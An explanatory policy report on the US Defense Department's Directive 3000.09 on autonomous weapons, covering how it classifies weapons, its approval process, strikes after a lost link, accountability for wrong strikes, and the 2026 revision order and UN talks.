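The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on when a weapon is allowed to strike after losing contact with its operator. It replaced a version from 2012. A rescue robot that loses contact can stop or turn back, but an armed drone whose operator has already chosen a target may carry on and strike it, with nobody able to call it off.

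The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

### How the directive sorts weapons

A weapon's category depends mainly on who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Senior review needed |
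|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies; the weapon may need no further input | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

"Semi-autonomous" has a narrower meaning in the directive than in robotics. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in by itself. The operator may have no control after choosing the target. For example, a missile that nobody can steer after launch is semi-autonomous if an operator chose what it would hit.

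An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific target group, so a weapon ordered to destroy any such tank it finds is autonomous.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. An unarmed reconnaissance drone is not covered, even if its pictures lead directly to an attack.

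### What counts as appropriate judgement

A Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

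There is a good reason the directive doesn't set one fixed rule for how much judgement a person must exercise. Someone with ten minutes to study a parked vehicle can exercise far more judgement than a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile, so a rule strict enough for the parked vehicle would be impossible for the crew to follow. But without a fixed rule, a breach is hard to prove, because the directive offers no way to settle a disagreement between two officers about whether ten seconds was enough.

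The requirements for testing are more definite. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", enemies who change their methods in response to it. This is demanding, because an enemy who learns how a drone recognises tanks will start disguising them, and earlier trials will no longer resemble the mission. But the directive sets no pass mark. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and has a senior official oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. By the formula for error-free trials, a missile would need 299 successful live firings in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it errs less than 1% of the time.

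After the weapon enters service, testers must still check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, using simulation wherever feasible. Engineers must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. These aims conflict because every quick correction produces a version with less evidence of its safety.

Displays have to make clear to trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will. A display like that might have prevented the order that unintentionally let a Patriot battery fire in 2003. The armed services also have to certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement, and make sure they understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including what an enemy might do to it.

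This should reduce overtrust, but the directive does not mention automation bias or require anyone to measure how often operators accept a wrong recommendation. The experiment with West Point cadets measured this, and testers could do the same during a weapon's trials.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

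Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area that commanders intend. Before fielding, they check that the tests were realistic and that the displays and training have been shown to work. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking equipment, not people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to handle each one. It appears to cover Patriot's automatic mode, which a battery was using when it killed a Navy pilot in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for judgement, testing and training.

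That need for speed justifies automatic firing, but the exemption also removes a check from the situations where supervisors have the least time to notice a mistake.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". A modified weapon needs a new review only if its software, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference, so a drone that receives new software every week could change greatly through small updates without triggering a new review.

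Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That goes further than the text, which describes how such a weapon could be approved without establishing whether any has been.

### When the link fails after the operator has chosen

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if the communications link weakened or failed, they would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications.

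Much of the old rule remains in the definitions. A weapon designed to select new targets after losing its communications link is not semi-autonomous, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. But the old rule was easier to use, because an engineer could turn it directly into a test.

Under a general rule in the 2023 directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. If it has also lost its link, it can't get that input and must stop. Losing the link doesn't by itself require a weapon to stop, so a drone that is still following the right tank, in the right area and within the time allowed, may continue.

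Suppose an operator selects a tank, or a formation of tanks, and the link then fails:

| What the drone does next | How the directive seems to classify it |
|---|---|
| Keeps tracking the selected tank and strikes it | Semi-autonomous |
| Loses sight of the tank, then attacks a similar vehicle nearby | Semi-autonomous only if its designers and users had good reason to expect a correct match |
| Searches for members of a formation that has scattered | Unclear |
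| Searches for any tank of the same model | Autonomous |

Just Security describes a scenario in which reconnaissance spots a group of tanks and a commander launches a drone swarm against them 20 minutes later. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have dispersed to find cover, and the swarm would have to decide which tanks in the area had belonged to the group.

A longer delay gives the drone more chances to mistake another vehicle for its target. If a tank can drive at 30 km/h, then two minutes after the operator selects it, it could be anywhere within 1 km, a circle of about 3 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 km, a circle of 314 square kilometres. Suppose there is one other vehicle per square kilometre and the drone mistakes 1% of them for the target. Although its software is equally accurate in both cases, a drone that checked the whole circle would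 find an average of 0.03 false matches after two minutes and about three after 20.

The surroundings also change. If there is a 1% chance in any given minute that a civilian arrives near the target, the chance that at least one has arrived is about 0.2% after ten seconds and 18% after 20 minutes. An operator's choice of target is therefore reliable only for a limited time, and a sensible design would make it expire. The directive allows for this by requiring a time limit, but the people using the weapon decide how long it is.

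The military argument for letting a drone continue its attack after it loses its link is strong. If every drone broke off, an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack. A drone that breaks off must also take its explosives somewhere, which is risky. These arguments are convincing for the last few seconds before a strike on a target still in the drone's view, but much weaker for a long search, because the operator's original information goes out of date.

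The operators of an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, be able to end an attack even if the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming and weakened communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a weapon supervised by radio would have to stop when it lost the signal. Otherwise it would no longer be operator-supervised and could lose its exemption from senior review. A manufacturer could argue that a weapon designed to work without a link has not failed when it loses that link. The directive does not specify which reading is correct.

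### Drones that blur the categories

Drones used in the war between Russia and Ukraine show how hard the directive's definitions are to apply, although it binds neither country. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators chose the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could also adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with its camera, and detonate by itself.

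The drones were semi-autonomous if they only ranked aircraft that an operator had already picked, but autonomous if they could find other aircraft after the signal failed. The public description uses the word "identify", which could mean either.

Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous weapon. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator. If so, it is autonomous under the directive, whether or not it has a working link to an operator. But the description comes from Russia's opponent, and the weapon's ability to select targets does not show how often its users let it do so.

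A similar dispute concerns the Turkish Kargu-2. A 2021 UN report described its use without a data link to an operator against retreating forces in Libya, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

These disputes are hard to resolve because the directive classifies a weapon partly by what people intend it to do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but they need an operator's approval to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A new setting or order could therefore move the same aircraft into a different category.

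This approach makes sense for a disciplined military because it regulates what soldiers do with a weapon. The directive also forbids US commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would require senior review unless they first get approval from that review. But one government cannot check another's intentions by looking at its drones, so definitions like these would be difficult to enforce in a treaty.

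### Who answers for the strike

Suppose the drone loses its link, mistakes a farm tractor for the selected tank and kills the driver. People made all the decisions that mattered before the link failed. Engineers chose how the software would match a target, testers judged that it worked well enough, a commander set the area and time limit, and an operator picked the tank. After the link failed, only the limits built into the drone could stop it, such as a timer, a boundary or a rule to break off if the match was poor.

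The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. It also keeps Defense Department personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI, but does not divide that responsibility among them. According to Just Security, it is unclear in the case of the scattered tanks whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

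The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. The programmers could not have predicted what it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The best reply is that a commander who uses a weapon knowing it sometimes errs has accepted that risk, as an artillery officer does when firing at a position nobody can see. This argument works if the commander had an honest estimate of the error rate in those conditions. If the developer hid bad test results, or nobody tested the drone near farm machinery, much of the responsibility moves to people far from the battlefield.

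War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an honest mistake might still leave no individual criminally liable, although the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do. The operator could also become a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for other people's mistakes.

Good records would help investigators avoid this. The directive requires technology and data that the relevant personnel can audit. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, and without a link it cannot send a record of its last seconds. Investigators would have to rely on what the control station had stored: the image the operator saw, the limits the commander set, and the software version with its test results.

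### Control, judgement or command

Many governments and campaigners think "appropriate judgement" is too weak and prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. That phrase can also be criticised as vague, and in 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions to make it precise.

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
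- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for the results.

A drone fails the tracking condition if a bus pulls up and its commander would have called off the strike, but the drone cannot recognise a bus. It fails the tracing condition if nobody with a say in the attack understood that its software confuses tractors with tanks. Neither condition requires a live link to an operator, so a drone acting on its own could meet both. A drone could fail the tracing condition even if an operator approves every shot, if that operator does not understand the software.

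This account usefully connects control to the reasons for an attack and to someone who can answer for it, so pressing a button is not enough to count as control. But tracking is hard to test because nobody can list every relevant reason in advance. A strict reading would also rule out many homing missiles that armed forces have used for decades, since they cannot recognise a bus either.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed limits that are easier to check than a weapon's responsiveness to moral reasons, which nobody can inspect. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants restrictions on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. An inspector could, for example, ask to see a drone's time limit.

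The United States has preferred the term "judgement" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex, with hardly any judgement. The drone-strike experiment supports this, since the volunteers had complete control over the final decision and still gave way to random advice. The US also argued that automation can carry out a commander's intentions more accurately than a person steering by hand.

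However, judgement without control can go out of date. A commander may think carefully at 9.00 about a strike planned for 9.20, but if the link fails at 9.10 and a school bus arrives at 9.15, the commander cannot stop the strike. Judgement also leaves little evidence, and the word "appropriate" lets the armed forces assess their own compliance.

A newer phrase, proposed in 2026, is "meaningful human command". Command is the authority to set a mission's aims and limits, together with responsibility for the outcome. One argument for this standard is that it resembles how armed forces already delegate. An officer gives a patrol its orders and answers for them, without controlling each shot it fires. Orders also still apply when a radio link is lost, and they suit a swarm whose commander cannot check a hundred robots separately.

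The comparison with a patrol is also the main problem, because soldiers can see when an order no longer makes sense and have a duty to refuse one that is clearly unlawful. A drone has no such duty and may not detect that circumstances have changed, so its commander has to anticipate what a soldier would have handled on the spot. Without firm limits, people could use "command" as a euphemism for letting machines choose whom to attack.

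All three standards could give the same answer for a drone that loses its link seconds before hitting a tank its operator selected. They differ on a weapon sent to spend several hours finding its own targets over a wide area. The US standard could permit it after senior review, and so could a loose version of command, but most supporters of meaningful human control would object. In that case, the word "control" has the advantage of drawing attention to what people can still change after launch, which is easy to overlook when the standard is "judgement" or "command".

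### The order to revise the directive

The White House memorandum of June 2026 aims to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains". Its 90-day deadline for revising the directive passed around September. No revised directive had been made public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it.

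Just Security recommends updating the directive rather than completely rewriting it. The Pentagon should explain how tightly a "specific target group" must be defined, and whether a weapon may pursue a group that has scattered. It should also say how the directive applies to AI agents that help plan attacks. The present definitions cover individual weapons, but an AI program in a headquarters could influence the choice of target long before anyone launches a weapon. Restoring the explicit rule on lost communications would also be useful, and would require only a small change.

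Congress could set firmer rules, because the Pentagon can change a directive by itself but not a law. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but both chambers would have to pass them before they could become law.

### The UN talks

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible international instrument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records how governments responded to the elements.

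The agreed text describes lethal autonomous weapons and requires both "control" and "human judgment", two rival terms. The US delegation praised the result. Russia also accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it should take, so countries can agree on the words and still disagree about what those words require.

Several governments regretted what the text left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply judgement and control. France said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters were among the subjects still to be settled, which is a central question for any weapon that operates without a link.

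The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Two days in, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters.

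The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

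Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process in which no single country could block an agreement. Governments took that route to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties won wide support, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks, arguing that rules on autonomous weapons would do less if the countries that build most of them stayed outside.
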